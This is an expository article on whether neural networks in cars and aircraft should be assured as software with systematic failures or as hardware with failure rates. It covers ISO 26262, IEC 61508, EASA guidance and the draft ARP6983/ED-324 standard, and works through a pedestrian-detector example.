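# Assuring Neural Networks as Software or as Hardware with Failure Rates

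## Random and systematic failures in safety standards

Functional safety is the branch of safety engineering that deals with harm caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Its main standard for road vehicles is ISO 26262, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) first published in 2011 as the automotive version of a general industrial standard, IEC 61508. The first edition applied to passenger cars of up to 3.5 tonnes. The second, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), added trucks, buses and motorcycles. Carmakers follow the standard voluntarily, at least partly for commercial advantage, according to *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from the aviation, rail and car industries.

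Engineers who work to ISO 26262 treat faults in a vehicle's electronics in one of two ways. They keep the rate of physical hardware failures below a numerical limit. They try to remove design mistakes, which include every mistake in software, through disciplined development, and they assign no rate to any that remain. Neural networks do not fit neatly into this division because they run as software, yet practically every network trained for a task like recognising pedestrians still makes some errors, and engineers can measure how often. Some engineers have therefore proposed assuring networks the way they assure hardware.

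### How a hazard gets its ASIL

Suppose a car has a front camera, a neural network that looks for pedestrians in each image, and brakes that respond to what the network finds. If the network misses a pedestrian, the car may hit that person. The network can also report a pedestrian where there is none, so that the car brakes hard for no reason and the driver behind may run into it.

Work under ISO 26262 starts from hazards like these. *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems* (Van Eikema Hommes, 2016), a report for the US road-safety agency, describes the procedure. For each hazard, analysts rate the severity of the harm, the exposure (how likely the car is to be in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous) and the controllability (how likely the driver or someone else is to avoid the harm). A table in the standard converts the three ratings into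 an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A, the least demanding, to D. A hazard that falls below A gets the label QM, for "quality management", and needs only the manufacturer's normal quality process.

The report works through one case. A driver leaves a highway on a tightly curved ramp with adaptive cruise control switched on. The front radar copes badly with the curve, the car does not slow enough, and it hits the vehicle ahead. Severity is S3, the highest class. But exposure is only E2 and controllability C0 or C1, and the table turns that combination into QM. Van Eikema Hommes doubts that anyone has shown the controllability rating to be right, given the trouble pilots have had when sharing control with cockpit automation. (Other driving situations might still raise the result, since a hazard takes the ASIL of its worst situation.)

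Exposure and controllability are probabilities of a sort, but the ASIL does not depend on how often the component itself fails. The level sets how much protection a hazard requires, and how engineers demonstrate that protection depends on the kind of failure they are guarding against.

### Random hardware failures and systematic failures

A random hardware failure occurs at an unpredictable time, but such failures follow a probability distribution across many pieces of hardware, according to the standard's vocabulary, which the engineering-software company Ansys reproduces in *ISO 26262 Definitions*. One example is the bit flip, called a "single event upset" in the glossary of Semiconductor Engineering's *ISO 26262*, in which a cosmic ray strikes a memory chip and changes a stored 0 into a 1 without lasting damage to the chip. In the pedestrian detector, the flipped bit might belong to one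 of the network's stored numbers, and the car might miss a pedestrian because of it. Engineers could not have predicted which car would be affected or when, but they can predict the rate of such events fairly well over many chips and many hours.

A systematic failure follows deterministically from a definite cause. Only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or the documentation can eliminate it, according to the entry *systematic failure* (2014) in Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary. For example, a programmer might type a minus in place of the plus in the formula that a car's software uses to compute its stopping distance on a slope, v² / (2(a + g sin θ)). Here v is the speed, a the deceleration that the brakes achieve on the flat, g the acceleration due to gravity and θ the angle of the road, positive uphill.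 The error has no effect on a level road, where sin θ is zero. On a 10% downhill grade, at 20 metres per second and with a equal to 7 m/s², the car needs about 33 metres to stop, but the software computes 25. Every car with that software makes the same error on every such hill, so anyone can reproduce it by recreating the conditions. Correcting the sign eliminates the error permanently.

Hardware failures can be systematic as well as random. Texas Instruments' *Types of Faults and Quantitative Random Hardware Failure Metrics* (2020) explains that a design bug in a chip is a systematic fault. An error in a car's specification would be one too. Software has no equivalent of a part wearing out or a cosmic ray striking a chip, so all of its own failures count as systematic.

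### A rate for hardware, methods for software

Under Part 5 of ISO 26262, which covers hardware development, a manufacturer estimates how often random hardware failures would violate a safety goal and compares the estimate with a target. A safety goal is a top-level requirement, such as "the car brakes for pedestrians". Engineers usually state these rates in FIT ("failures in time"), where one FIT is one failure in a billion hours of operation. The last column of the table below converts the targets into yearly events for a fleet of a million cars, each driven 300 hours a year.

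| ASIL | Target, per hour | Target, in FIT | Failures a year in the fleet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B | 10⁻⁷ | 100 | about 30 |
| C | 10⁻⁷ | 100 | about 30 |
| D | 10⁻⁸ | 10 | about 3 |

Texas Instruments lists these targets in FIT, and the chipmaker Infineon gives the same values per hour from the 2018 edition. Infineon's heading describes the figures as a "possible source" for the target, which leaves a manufacturer some room to derive it another way. According to In Compliance Magazine's *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics*, systems rated C or D must meet such targets, although the standard also lets engineers instead evaluate each possible cause of a violation separately.

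Engineers calculate whether a braking system meets the ASIL D figure rather than running it for a hundred million hours to check. They take a base failure rate for each part from a published model (Texas Instruments names Siemens' SN 29500 and the IEC's TR 62380), combine the rates according to how the parts depend on one another, and reduce the result to account for faults that built-in safety mechanisms catch. The 2018 edition promotes expressing the result as an average probability of failure per hour over the vehicle's operational lifetime. *Calculating Probability Metric for Random Hardware Failures (PMHF)* (2018) notes that reliability engineers had not commonly used this form before. The calculation excludes systematic failures, so a chip could still have a calculated rate of 10 FIT even if a design bug in it disabled the brakes in every car on the road.

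Part 6, on software, contains no such target. It contains methods, and the higher the ASIL, the more rigorous the methods a developer has to apply. Borg, Englund and colleagues (2019), in *Safely Entering the Deep*, mention two of them: inspection of the written code, and structural coverage, which measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. Developers must also trace each requirement down through the levels of the design and test its implementation at each level. (How much of this fits a neural network is a separate matter.)

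Functional safety standards give software no failure rate, partly because of a committee decision. *Random versus Systematic Failures*, by the safety consultancy exida, reports that those writing the standards included random failures in probabilistic analysis and left out systematic ones, reasoning that a change could fix a systematic failure permanently. DO-178C, the guidance for aircraft software, likewise states that the likelihood of a software error "cannot be quantified in the same way as for random hardware failures", and it rejects software reliability models for the same reason. Van Eikema Hommes, who reports this, adds that most software-related accidents come from flawed requirements, where the code works exactly as specified, so a count of coding errors would miss them.

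The committee's reasoning is persuasive for a fault like the wrong sign, because once someone finds and corrects it, the old version's failure rate no longer matters. The reasoning assumes that engineers can trace a failure to a fault and remove it.

### What a trained network is

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable parameters called weights, and a modern one may have hundreds of millions of them. The pedestrian detector takes the brightness of each pixel in an image as its input and outputs either "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian". To train it, engineers collect images, have people label them, and run an algorithm that gradually adjusts the weights so that the network's outputs match the labels as closely as possible. No programmer writes rules for what a pedestrian looks like. After training, the engineers freeze the weights and install the network in the car. To measure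 how well it works, they run it on labelled images not used in training. The test error is the share of these images it gets wrong, so 40 wrong outputs on 20,000 images is a test error of 0.2%.

That figure is almost never zero. Delseny and colleagues give three reasons, all intrinsic to learning from examples, which apply to the detector as follows.

- The engineers choose a form of network, and perhaps no setting of its weights reproduces the correct verdict on every possible image. The distance between the correct function and the best one available is the approximation error.
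- The training images are only a sample of what the camera will meet. The weights that suit the sample best differ somewhat from those that would suit the whole range of streets, weather and clothing. This is the estimation error, also known as the generalisation error.
- The training algorithm may stop at weights that are merely better than their near neighbours, and so miss the best ones for the sample. This is the optimisation error.

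The input can also be ambiguous. At dusk, a person behind a parked van may occupy so few pixels that nobody could tell from the image whether a person is there.

A missed pedestrian therefore has some features of both random and systematic failures. Like the wrong sign, it recurs whenever the same weights process the same image, and its cause lies in how the engineers built the network. But there is no line of code to correct. Engineers can add similar images and retrain, and the new network will probably detect that pedestrian, though it will still make errors on a somewhat different set of test images.

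### The question from the SMILE workshops

SMILE was a Swedish car industry research project on the safety of machine learning in vehicles, with the institute RISE, the truck maker AB Volvo, Volvo Cars and the engineering firms QRTech and Semcon. Its members held six workshops, using a camera-based animal detector as their example, and Borg and colleagues published the results in 2019. They list several questions that the workshops did not settle. One is whether it is possible "to treat DNN misclassifications as 'hardware failures'" (a DNN is a deep neural network) and, if so, whether the hardware target values in ISO 26262 apply. Others include what complete test coverage could mean for a network and which measure of accuracy belongs in its requirements.

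Comparing a network's test error with the failure rates in Part 5 requires a conversion, because Part 5 counts failures per hour and test error counts wrong verdicts per image. A misclassification also may not be a failure in the standard's sense, since ISO states that Part 5 does not address the "nominal performance" of electronic systems. If the camera, chip and code all work as built and the network still overlooks someone, one could argue that the error is part of the detector's nominal performance.

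The people revising ISO 26262 between 2016 and 2018 found the same gap. As Delseny and colleagues recount, they saw that a function's limitations could violate a safety goal without anything having failed, and a separate working group wrote a companion document, ISO/PAS 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality". It explicitly covers functions that use machine learning. In one annex, the example is an automatic emergency brake. Field data are used to estimate how likely rear-end collisions are without the brake, and this estimate is used to derive how many kilometres of driving data a manufacturer must collect to show that the brake is no more dangerous than that. Automotive practice therefore already had a place for statistical arguments about shortcomings other than random hardware failures, though outside Part 5.

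Practitioners at the time were not enthusiastic about statistics. The SMILE researchers also ran a survey in July and August 2017, which 49 people answered, including 20 from the car industry and 14 from aerospace. Respondents rated five groups of solutions for verifying machine learning and put probabilistic methods last, just behind process guidelines. They put simulated test cases first, with 18 calling them extremely promising and another 12 moderately so. I would not rely heavily on this ranking.

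The researchers recruited the 49 respondents through their own network and LinkedIn groups, and none considered themselves an expert in machine learning. The category was also broad, covering uncertainty calculation, Bayesian analysis and confidence intervals, and the researchers did not ask about treating misclassifications as hardware failures. The results reflect the views of a small group of safety engineers in 2017, before the second edition of ISO 26262 appeared.

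### Two ways to frame a network's errors

One answer to the SMILE question is that a network is software and its errors are systematic failures. In this software framing, engineers assure the pedestrian detector through requirements, development discipline, review, structured testing and, where possible, mathematical proof. They specify which pedestrians it must detect and under what conditions, check the training images against that specification, and investigate the errors they find, but they don't claim a failure rate.

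The hardware framing instead treats the detector's remaining errors as a property of the component, like bit flips in a memory chip. Engineers set a maximum failure rate for the detector and use measurements to show that it stays below that rate. The measurements may come from test images, trial drives or the record of earlier service, the last of which is known in the standards as a "proven in use" argument.

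## How a deterministic network can have a failure probability

The hardware framing requires a failure rate, but a trained network seems unable to have one because it is deterministic. Once engineers freeze the pedestrian detector's weights, the same image always produces the same output. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) therefore describes the errors of such a network as systematic.

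EUROCAE, which writes technical standards for aviation equipment in Europe, has a working group on AI whose page, *WG-114*, attributes "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" to AI systems. But Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at two helicopter manufacturers and an avionics company, write in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the outputs of machine learning systems are "neither random nor unpredictable". That is true of any network that stops learning before it goes into service, which is the only kind at issue here.

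A driver would still find the detector's errors irregular, because nobody can predict when the car will next meet a scene that the network gets wrong. The car might go three weeks without an error and then brake twice in one afternoon when nobody is there. Schäbe, in *Systematic Failures in Functional Safety and the Probability Measure* (2025), makes the same observation about systematic failures in general. Each has a definite cause, but the environment triggers that cause at random times, so the failures appear "in a stochastic manner". The paper is mainly about hardware, though one of its examples is a software error that has no effect until some outside influence activates it.

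### Adding up the errors

Suppose that only a limited number of different images exist. In use, each image x turns up with some probability P(x), and the full list of these probabilities is the operational profile. Let e(x) be 1 if the network's output on x is wrong and 0 if it is right. Over a long run of N images, x turns up about N × P(x) times and adds e(x) errors each time. Adding up the errors over all the images and dividing by N gives the share of outputs that are wrong:

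failure probability = Σ P(x) · e(x), summed over every possible input x

This is Pai's definition (with an integral instead of the sum if the inputs vary continuously). The network determines e(x), which stays fixed as long as the weights do, while the weather, the roads and the people on the roads determine P(x).

A detector with only four possible inputs shows how the sum behaves. The probabilities in the table are invented.

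| Input | Network's output | e(x) | P(x) in summer | P(x) in winter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Empty road | no pedestrian | 0 | 0.9000 | 0.9000 |
| Pedestrian in daylight | pedestrian | 0 | 0.0980 | 0.0900 |
| Life-size poster of a person at a bus stop | pedestrian | 1 | 0.0015 | 0.0015 |
| Pedestrian in dark clothes on an unlit road | no pedestrian | 1 | 0.0005 | 0.0085 |

In summer the failure probability is 0.0015 + 0.0005 = 0.0020, or 0.2%. In winter, when more people walk in the dark, it is 0.0015 + 0.0085 = 0.0100, or 1%. That is five times as high, although the network is unchanged.

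The total also hides the more alarming change. Among images that contain a pedestrian, the proportion that the network misses rises from about 0.5% to 8.6%. The total hides this because it counts braking for a poster and missing a person as one error each, and the poster's share has not changed. A safety engineer would compute a separate sum for each kind of wrong output. Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, likewise warn against simply counting classification errors and want engineers to weight them by importance.

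Machine learning researchers already called this sum the generalisation error under zero-one loss. A loss function assigns a penalty to each of a network's outputs, and the simplest one, the zero-one loss, assigns 1 to a wrong output and 0 to a right one. Pai uses "generalisation error" to mean the average penalty over new inputs from the conditions of use. (Delseny and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for the part of the error that comes from training on a limited sample.) Pai proves that, for a network that chooses between two answers, the generalisation error under zero-one loss equals the failure probability.

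The proof starts by writing the average penalty as a sum over all pairs of an input x and a correct answer y, with each penalty multiplied by the probability of that pair. Since the penalty depends only on x, we can first add up the probabilities of all pairs with the same x. These add up to P(x), which gives the sum above.

One step of the argument assumes that every image has a single correct answer. This is usually true of street images, but at dusk the same image of a dark shape behind a parked van might show a person three times out of ten and a rubbish bag the other seven. If the network outputs "no pedestrian" every time it receives that image, it is wrong 30% of the time, so e(x) is 0.3 instead of 0 or 1. The failure probability still exists, but part of it comes from the ambiguity of the image and would remain no matter what the network did.

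Pai's result means that test error can estimate the failure probability if the test images represent the operational profile. Nobody knows the profile of real traffic exactly, so nobody can calculate the true probability. Engineers who collected all their test images between May and August would measure about 0.2% for the four-input detector, but that estimate would be badly wrong by December.

### The case for borrowing from hardware

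Every large network still has errors after training, and there are too many possible inputs to find them one by one. In *Challenges in Using Neural Networks in Safety-Critical Applications*, Forsberg, Lindén and colleagues consider an image of 512 by 512 pixels in which each pixel can take any of 2²⁴ colours. The number of possible images has about 1.9 million digits. No training set can cover more than a tiny fraction of them, and Forsberg and colleagues conclude that engineers can obtain "only a statistical description" of what the network does.

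Ordinary software can also have more possible inputs than anyone could test, such as the combinations of speed and slope in the stopping-distance formula. But an engineer can find the wrong sign in that formula by reading it and comparing it with the physics. Engineers can't check the detector's weights this way because, as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out, people cannot interpret them. Nobody can identify the weights that implement a requirement such as "detect pedestrians in dark clothes" and check that they are correct.

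Repair also works differently, because retraining changes which images the network gets wrong. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that every input uses all of a network's neurons (its basic computing units) to some degree, so a change that corrects the output for one image can alter the outputs for others. A retrained detector might get 35 of 20,000 test images wrong instead of 40, but ten of those 35 might be images the old network got right. The engineers could find this out only by testing again. The standards committees' argument that a change removes a systematic failure for good therefore does not apply to retraining.

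Jens Braband and Hendrik Schäbe compare training a network to fitting a straight line through a scatter of points. Braband works for the railway supplier Siemens Mobility, and Schäbe, who also wrote the 2025 paper on systematic failures, was at the inspection company TÜV Rheinland at the time. The slope of a fitted line depends on which points are in the sample, so the slope and any predictions from it carry some statistical uncertainty. A network's weights also come from a sample, so its decisions will contain some errors.

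They then turn to IEC 61508, the general standard behind ISO 26262, which requires a control system to be predictable. An ordinary system is predictable if development methods have made systematic failures rare enough to neglect and random failures stay below a limit. They think a learned system can be predictable only statistically, so they would set aside part of the system's allowance for dangerous random failures to cover its errors. They mention λ_AI, a network failure rate that Putzer proposed in 2019, but criticize the proposal for lacking a concise definition.

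IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels, which serve the same purpose as the ASILs, and at levels 2 to 4 it recommends against using artificial intelligence for fault correction. Braband and Schäbe argue that this entry applies to AI that intervenes after a fault in the control system, where it would make the system's behaviour unpredictable, and not to a network that performs the system's normal function. Their reading fits the wording of the entry, though the entry was evidently not written with uses such as pedestrian detection in mind.

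Their account of where the randomness comes from is less convincing. They attribute the errors to "random behavior of the software itself", but the rule in their own worked example is deterministic, and its errors come from variation among the objects it sorts. The rule labels each object "left" or "right" by comparing one measurement with a fixed cut-off. The measurements in each group follow a bell curve, and the two curves overlap. If their centres are six standard deviations apart and the cut-off is halfway between them, about 0.13% of the objects in each group fall on the wrong side.

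The choice of training sample is a separate source of chance, but it is no longer a random process once the engineers freeze the weights. It leaves them uncertain about how good their one network is, without making the network's errors vary from car to car. Braband and Schäbe's main conclusion still holds after this correction, because the failure probability exists either way and somebody has to allow for it.

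### Where the analogy breaks down

IEC 61508, as Schäbe quotes it, defines a random hardware failure as the result of "one or more possible hardware degradation mechanisms", but nothing in a network degrades. This difference matters in practice because reliability engineers manage degradation by running new parts for a while before delivery, to remove the ones that fail early, and by replacing old parts before ageing sets in. Schäbe explains that both practices help keep the failure rate constant, which the usual calculations assume. Neither has a counterpart for the detector, because a fresh copy of the network makes exactly the same errors as the old one.

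Every copy of a network makes the same errors. At the ASIL D target, a fleet of a million cars would have about three dangerous hardware failures a year, normally in unrelated cars on unrelated days. But if a film distributor put life-size posters of an actor at bus stops across the country one Monday, every car with the four-input detector that passed one that week would brake for it. Averaged over ten years, the network might have the same failure rate as some electronic part, but its failures would come in bursts that affect thousands of cars at once. Because both copies would make the same error, a second computer running the same network in the same car would give no protection against the poster.

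Errors also cluster within a single drive. Suppose a camera takes 20 images a second and the network is wrong on 20 out of 10,000. The failure probability is 0.2% per image, however the errors are spread. If they are isolated, a correct output follows each one a twentieth of a second later, and the car would hardly react. But if they fall on 20 consecutive images of one pedestrian, the car would fail to detect that person for a full second, in which it travels 14 metres at 50 km/h.

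Pai accepts that successive camera images are not independent. In an example about an aircraft braking system, he assumes independence when setting the performance requirements, but says engineers must not rely on that assumption when checking whether the finished system meets those requirements.

The winter column of the table shows that the failure probability depends on the network's surroundings as well as the network itself, which is a further difficulty. Schäbe gives two conditions for carrying a probability over to a new setting. It must still make sense to speak of a probability there, and its value must not have changed. Schäbe illustrates a violation of the first condition with a hacker who attacks a system. An attacker might, for example, design a sticker that makes the detector miss people. The errors would then occur when the attacker chose, so records of ordinary traffic could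 not be used to predict them. The change from summer to winter violates only the second condition.

Schäbe notes that a mechanical part also fails at a different rate when its load is heavier than in the laboratory. But engineers can usually name the stresses that affect a part's failure rate, such as load, temperature and voltage, and specify limits for them. Nobody has a comparable list for street scenes, where a fashion for long dark coats might change the failure rate. Pai proposes describing the intended conditions of use in detail and claiming a constant failure probability only for a period in which the inputs are likely to keep the same distribution. This is sensible, but it makes the claim much narrower than a handbook failure rate for a resistor.

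The network can still have a failure probability despite these objections, but engineers cannot apply the usual hardware calculations to it, such as assuming a constant failure rate for the life of the car or multiplying the failure probabilities of two copies.

### Ordinary software fails with some probability too

The sum Σ P(x) · e(x) applies to the stopping-distance software with the minus sign as well as to neural networks. Suppose the software's underestimate is dangerous only on downhill grades steeper than 5%. In a flat region, perhaps one braking manoeuvre in 200 happens on such a grade, and in a mountainous region one in ten. The software's failure probability per braking manoeuvre is then 0.5% in the flat region and 10% in the mountainous one. The program is deterministic and its error is a systematic fault, but it still has a failure probability that depends on the operational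 profile.

The idea came to networks from conventional software. Pai cites work by Dong and colleagues (2023) that defines reliability for network classifiers using two concepts from software reliability, the operational profile and the probability of failure on demand. Schäbe's statement that nobody has ever described systematic failures with probabilistic models is therefore too sweeping if applied to software. DO-178C, the guidance for aircraft software, rejected software reliability models, so such models must have existed.

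On this view, networks differ from other software only in degree. According to Schäbe, standards could leave out software's failure probability for so long because the measures against systematic failures were meant to make them negligible compared with random ones. Systematic failures may well be negligible in a short, carefully reviewed braking program, although this is hard to verify. They are plainly not negligible in a detector that gets one image in 500 wrong. The detector's errors are also harder to remove. Correcting the minus sign in the braking program fixes the error on every downhill grade at once, whereas a network's errors may be scattered among inputs with nothing obvious in common.

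Even if the probability exists, engineers may not be able to estimate it well enough. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, observes that the techniques in IEC 61508 cannot handle "black box" software, whose inner workings resist analysis, and that engineers usually regard trained networks this way. Statistical techniques could in theory fill the gap, but Ladkin calls their use for safety-related software "controversial". This controversy is older than neural networks and applies to them too. If a given amount of testing cannot support a claim of one dangerous failure in a hundred million hours for a hand-written program, it cannot support that claim for a neural-network detector either.

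### The dispute in aviation

Aircraft safety assessments set numerical limits on how often a dangerous condition may arise, and engineers divide each limit among the parts of a system. In conventional aircraft, Pai notes, they do so only for hardware. Software receives a development assurance level instead, which determines how rigorous its development has to be. (The levels run from A, the most demanding, to E, so the order is the reverse of the ASILs.)

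The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) restates this convention in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024. According to EASA, safety assessments treat only hardware as subject to random failure and do not quantify the reliability of software as such. Yet a few pages later, the agency asks applicants to do something very close to that for learned models, by listing the ways a model can fail, choosing performance measures, and using these to estimate conservatively how probable each failure mode is.

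EASA suggests one way of doing this. The applicant measures the model's error on the data used to develop it and adds a margin for the generalisation gap, which is how much higher the error may be on new data. The applicant then works out how later processing changes the result, for example if the system reacts only after several detections in a row. EASA cautions that these errors are averages, so it also wants applicants to look for conditions in which the error is unusually high and either restrict the system's use there or add some other protection. For the four-input detector, applicants would find the high error on the unlit road, which is hidden in the 0.2% average.

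EASA relies on a disciplined development process, which it calls learning assurance, as well as on measurement. It distinguishes uncertainty that more or better data would reduce from randomness in the data themselves, such as sensor noise. Applicants address the reducible kind mainly through learning assurance and account for the rest in their numerical estimates. The concept paper therefore already combines the software and hardware approaches. EASA acknowledges in a footnote that relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis "is challenging" and needs further investigation. At first, it will not accept learned components that include items at levels A or B.

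Pai had questioned an earlier draft of that document in August 2023, in a message to the System Safety mailing list. The message, *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates* (Pai, 2023), asked whether learned models have failure modes and failure rates at all. The question had come up in a joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE International, and Pai reported that opinion there was split in the same way as over conventional software. He thought that EASA's acceptance of failure rates for models contradicted its position that software has none. The list's *August 2023 Archives by date* (2023) shows no reply under that subject line for the rest of the month.

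EASA says only that assessors do not quantify a failure probability for software. The contradiction is real if the convention means that software cannot have one. Under EASA's wording, assessors can omit the figure for conventional software if they trust the development process to have removed nearly all the errors, and still require it for a model known to be wrong some of the time. By 2025 Pai himself was assigning a failure probability to a network. In the analysis of the aircraft braking system, he includes the network's errors alongside hardware failures, which he calls a departure from conventional practice. He labels the errors "insufficient performance" to distinguish them from the hardware failures.

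The joint committee has been drafting a standard, to be numbered ARP6983 at SAE and ED-324 at EUROCAE. Its members described the seventh draft to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in August 2025. According to their slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a deployed model "is software" and is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. Only the supporting hardware, such as sensors, graphics processors and memory, counts as random. Yet on the same slide, the members call the approach "performance-based" and equate safety in machine learning with "performance at thresholds and error acceptance".

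These statements are compatible if "correct" means that the model meets a requirement that permits some errors. Suppose the detector may miss at most one pedestrian image in 100. The detector in the table meets this requirement in summer, when it misses about 0.5%, but the same software fails it in winter, when it misses 8.6%. Such a requirement therefore has to specify the operational profile, and whoever checks it has to measure a failure rate, even if the standard never uses that term.

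The draft covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service, and only up to level C. Meanwhile, the FAA has proceeded case by case. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the FAA's agreement with Collins Aerospace on how to show compliance for a small network that recommends cruising altitudes. The function is at level D, and the pilot can ignore the advice.

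EASA published its first proposal for formal rules in November 2025, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), and planned a second for 2026. EASA (2026) also released a third issue of the concept paper for comment until 12 August. This issue extends the paper to more kinds of AI and to operations without a human present.

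The joint standard, ED-324, is late. In August 2025 the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from SAE's first ballot and hoped to publish in June 2026. In late October 2026 EUROCAE still listed the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. The accompanying use cases, which should show engineers how to apply the standard, are due in mid-2027.

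## What the software framing asks for, and how much of it fits a network

Part 6 of ISO 26262 is based on the principle that developing software with rigour that matches its ASIL reduces the remaining risk to an acceptable level. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) went through Part 6 requirement by requirement to see how far this principle applies to machine learning. They used the standard's first edition (2011) and assumed that a network would be one component in a system of otherwise ordinary software.

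Of the 83 methods counted, about half concern the architecture around the components and how engineers put them together and test the whole. The other 42 concern writing and checking a single component, such as the pedestrian detector.

| Methods for a single component | Number | Salay and Czarnecki's verdict for machine learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coding guidelines | 8 | Not directly relevant, though a few could make a model easier to interpret |
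| Notations for describing the design | 4 | Usable |
| Design principles for source code | 10 | Not applicable |
| Review, analysis and proof | 8 | Usable in general, but heavily dependent on an interpretable model |
| Types of unit test | 5 | Four usable, some only with changes |
| Ways of deriving test cases | 4 | Partly usable, for want of a complete specification |
| Coverage measures | 3 | Not directly applicable, but similar measures exist |

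The earlier *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) counts 75 methods, 34 of them at the level of a single component. The difference is eight, the number of coding guidelines, so the earlier count probably left them out. About 40% of the 34 do not apply to machine learning, and others need adapting. Most of those that apply unchanged are tests that ignore how a component works inside. Henriksson's doctoral thesis, *Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning* (2023), repeats the counts of 75 and 34. By Henriksson's summary, roughly two in three methods at ASIL D either do not apply or need adapting.

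A count like this gives a naming convention the same weight as a mathematical proof. The 2018 report has a more informative calculation, which covers only verification (checking the design and code against the specification) and testing (running the code). Salay and Czarnecki counted a recommended method once and a highly recommended one twice, and averaged over the four ASILs. They then removed, one at a time, the Part 6 assumptions that the specification is complete and that people can interpret the implementation. Without a complete specification, about half of the methods in each group remain usable. With a complete specification but an implementation that people can't interpret, 97% of the testing methods remain usable but only 26% of the verification methods.

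The pedestrian detector has neither a complete specification nor an interpretable implementation. Salay and Czarnecki give no figure for that combination, but limits can be calculated from the figures they do give. At most 26% of the verification methods can still apply. For testing, the lack of a specification rules out 48% of the methods and the lack of interpretability rules out at most another 3%, so about half still apply.

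### Tracing requirements

In the stopping-distance program, an engineer can trace the requirement "allow for the slope of the road" to the term g sin θ in the formula, and from there to a test on a 10% downhill grade. This kind of tracing shows that every requirement is implemented in code and tested, and that all the code serves a requirement.

For the detector, the trace fails at the first step, because nobody can completely specify what a pedestrian looks like. Salay and Czarnecki try two rules. The first is that a standing object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head in the right places is very probably a pedestrian, but this misses a person in a wheelchair. The second is that an object more than 8 feet tall is very probably not a pedestrian, but most shorter objects aren't pedestrians either, and the rule doesn't exclude them. The first rule is also hard to apply to pixels, because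 a program would have to recognise a leg, and "leg" is as hard to define as "pedestrian".

The training images do not make up for the missing specification, because a specification covers every input of a certain kind, including inputs nobody has thought of, while a training set covers only the images in it. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety functions that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted word for word as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), describes a further difficulty. Engineers usually design the safety measures in conventional software so that they do not interfere with one another, which lets engineers check each measure separately. But if engineers add night-time images to a training set to reduce one risk, those images also affect how the network handles every other situation.

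Salay and Czarnecki therefore replace the complete specification with two partial ones. The first states the properties engineers can define exactly, such as that the detector's output must not change when the whole scene moves one pixel to the right. The second specifies the data. For example, it might require 2,000 images of people in dark clothes on unlit roads. An engineer could then trace the hazard of missing someone at night to that requirement, to the images that meet it and to the test results on similar images. This trace is useful evidence, but it doesn't include the network's weights, and only testing can show what the network learned from the images.

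They also propose that engineers check, before development starts, whether a function can be specified completely. If it can, they must program it and may not use machine learning. Engineers can completely specify "detect obstacles within 10 metres" and implement it with radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and conventional signal processing, but they cannot completely specify "detect pedestrians within 10 metres". A car that only has to avoid hitting people may not need a pedestrian detector, because the obstacle requirement is the stricter of the two.

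### Reading the implementation

Part 6's coding rules discourage constructs that tend to hide mistakes, such as using one variable name for two purposes. Colleagues then read the code in a walk-through or an inspection, which is how a reviewer would catch the wrong sign in the stopping-distance formula. Static analysis tools also search the code for errors without running it.

Suppose instead that one of the detector's weights is 0.31 when −0.31 would have been better. Both values are legal, so no coding rule or analysis tool would flag the error, and a reviewer can't tell which is right. Salay and Czarnecki therefore treat walk-throughs and inspections as usable only for models that people can interpret. Losing these reviews removes a valuable check. As they point out, everyone is an expert on pedestrians, so a reader who could follow the detector's reasoning would notice bad logic even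 without a specification.

One proposal would require developers to choose the most interpretable type of model that can do the job, and to justify anything less interpretable in the safety case (the documented argument that the system is safe enough). This would exclude needlessly obscure models, but probably wouldn't change which type developers choose for camera images. The 2017 paper suggests rewriting the coding rules in terms of their purpose, so that the standard would call for accepted ways of making an implementation clearer. Such a rule would accommodate unusual programming languages better, but before developers could apply it to a network, somebody would have to find techniques that make millions of weights clear.

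### Why coverage reveals so little

Part 6 lists three versions of structural coverage. Statement coverage requires the tests to run every statement, and branch coverage requires every decision to go both ways. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If the stopping-distance program had a separate branch for downhill roads and the engineers tested it only on flat and uphill roads, the coverage report would show that this branch never ran, and they would know to add a downhill test.

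The program that runs a trained network, the inference code, has very few branches. In simplified form, it does the following for each neuron, one layer after another:

1. Multiply each of the neuron's inputs by the corresponding weight.
2. Add up the products and a constant.
3. If the sum is below zero, replace it with zero.
4. Pass the result to the next layer.

Running the program on a single image executes all of these statements. With thousands of neurons in the detector, some sums will almost certainly be positive and others negative, so the same image also covers both branches of step 3. That decision has only one condition, so the image achieves full MC/DC too. An untrained network with random weights would reach 100% just as easily. Full coverage shows that the tests exercised the arithmetic, but everything the network learned is in the numbers it uses.

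TR 5469 attributes the difference to structure. The structure of hand-written code corresponds to some degree to the structure of the problem, so a branch for downhill roads can reveal that no test covers driving downhill. Most models learned from data lack this correspondence.

Salay and Czarnecki mention two substitutes that researchers have proposed. Neuron coverage measures the share of neurons that at least one test input activates, and the other adapts MC/DC to networks. Unlike statement coverage, these measures depend on the weights. But engineers don't add individual neurons to meet particular requirements, so when a neuron stays inactive in every test, they still don't know which situation they forgot.

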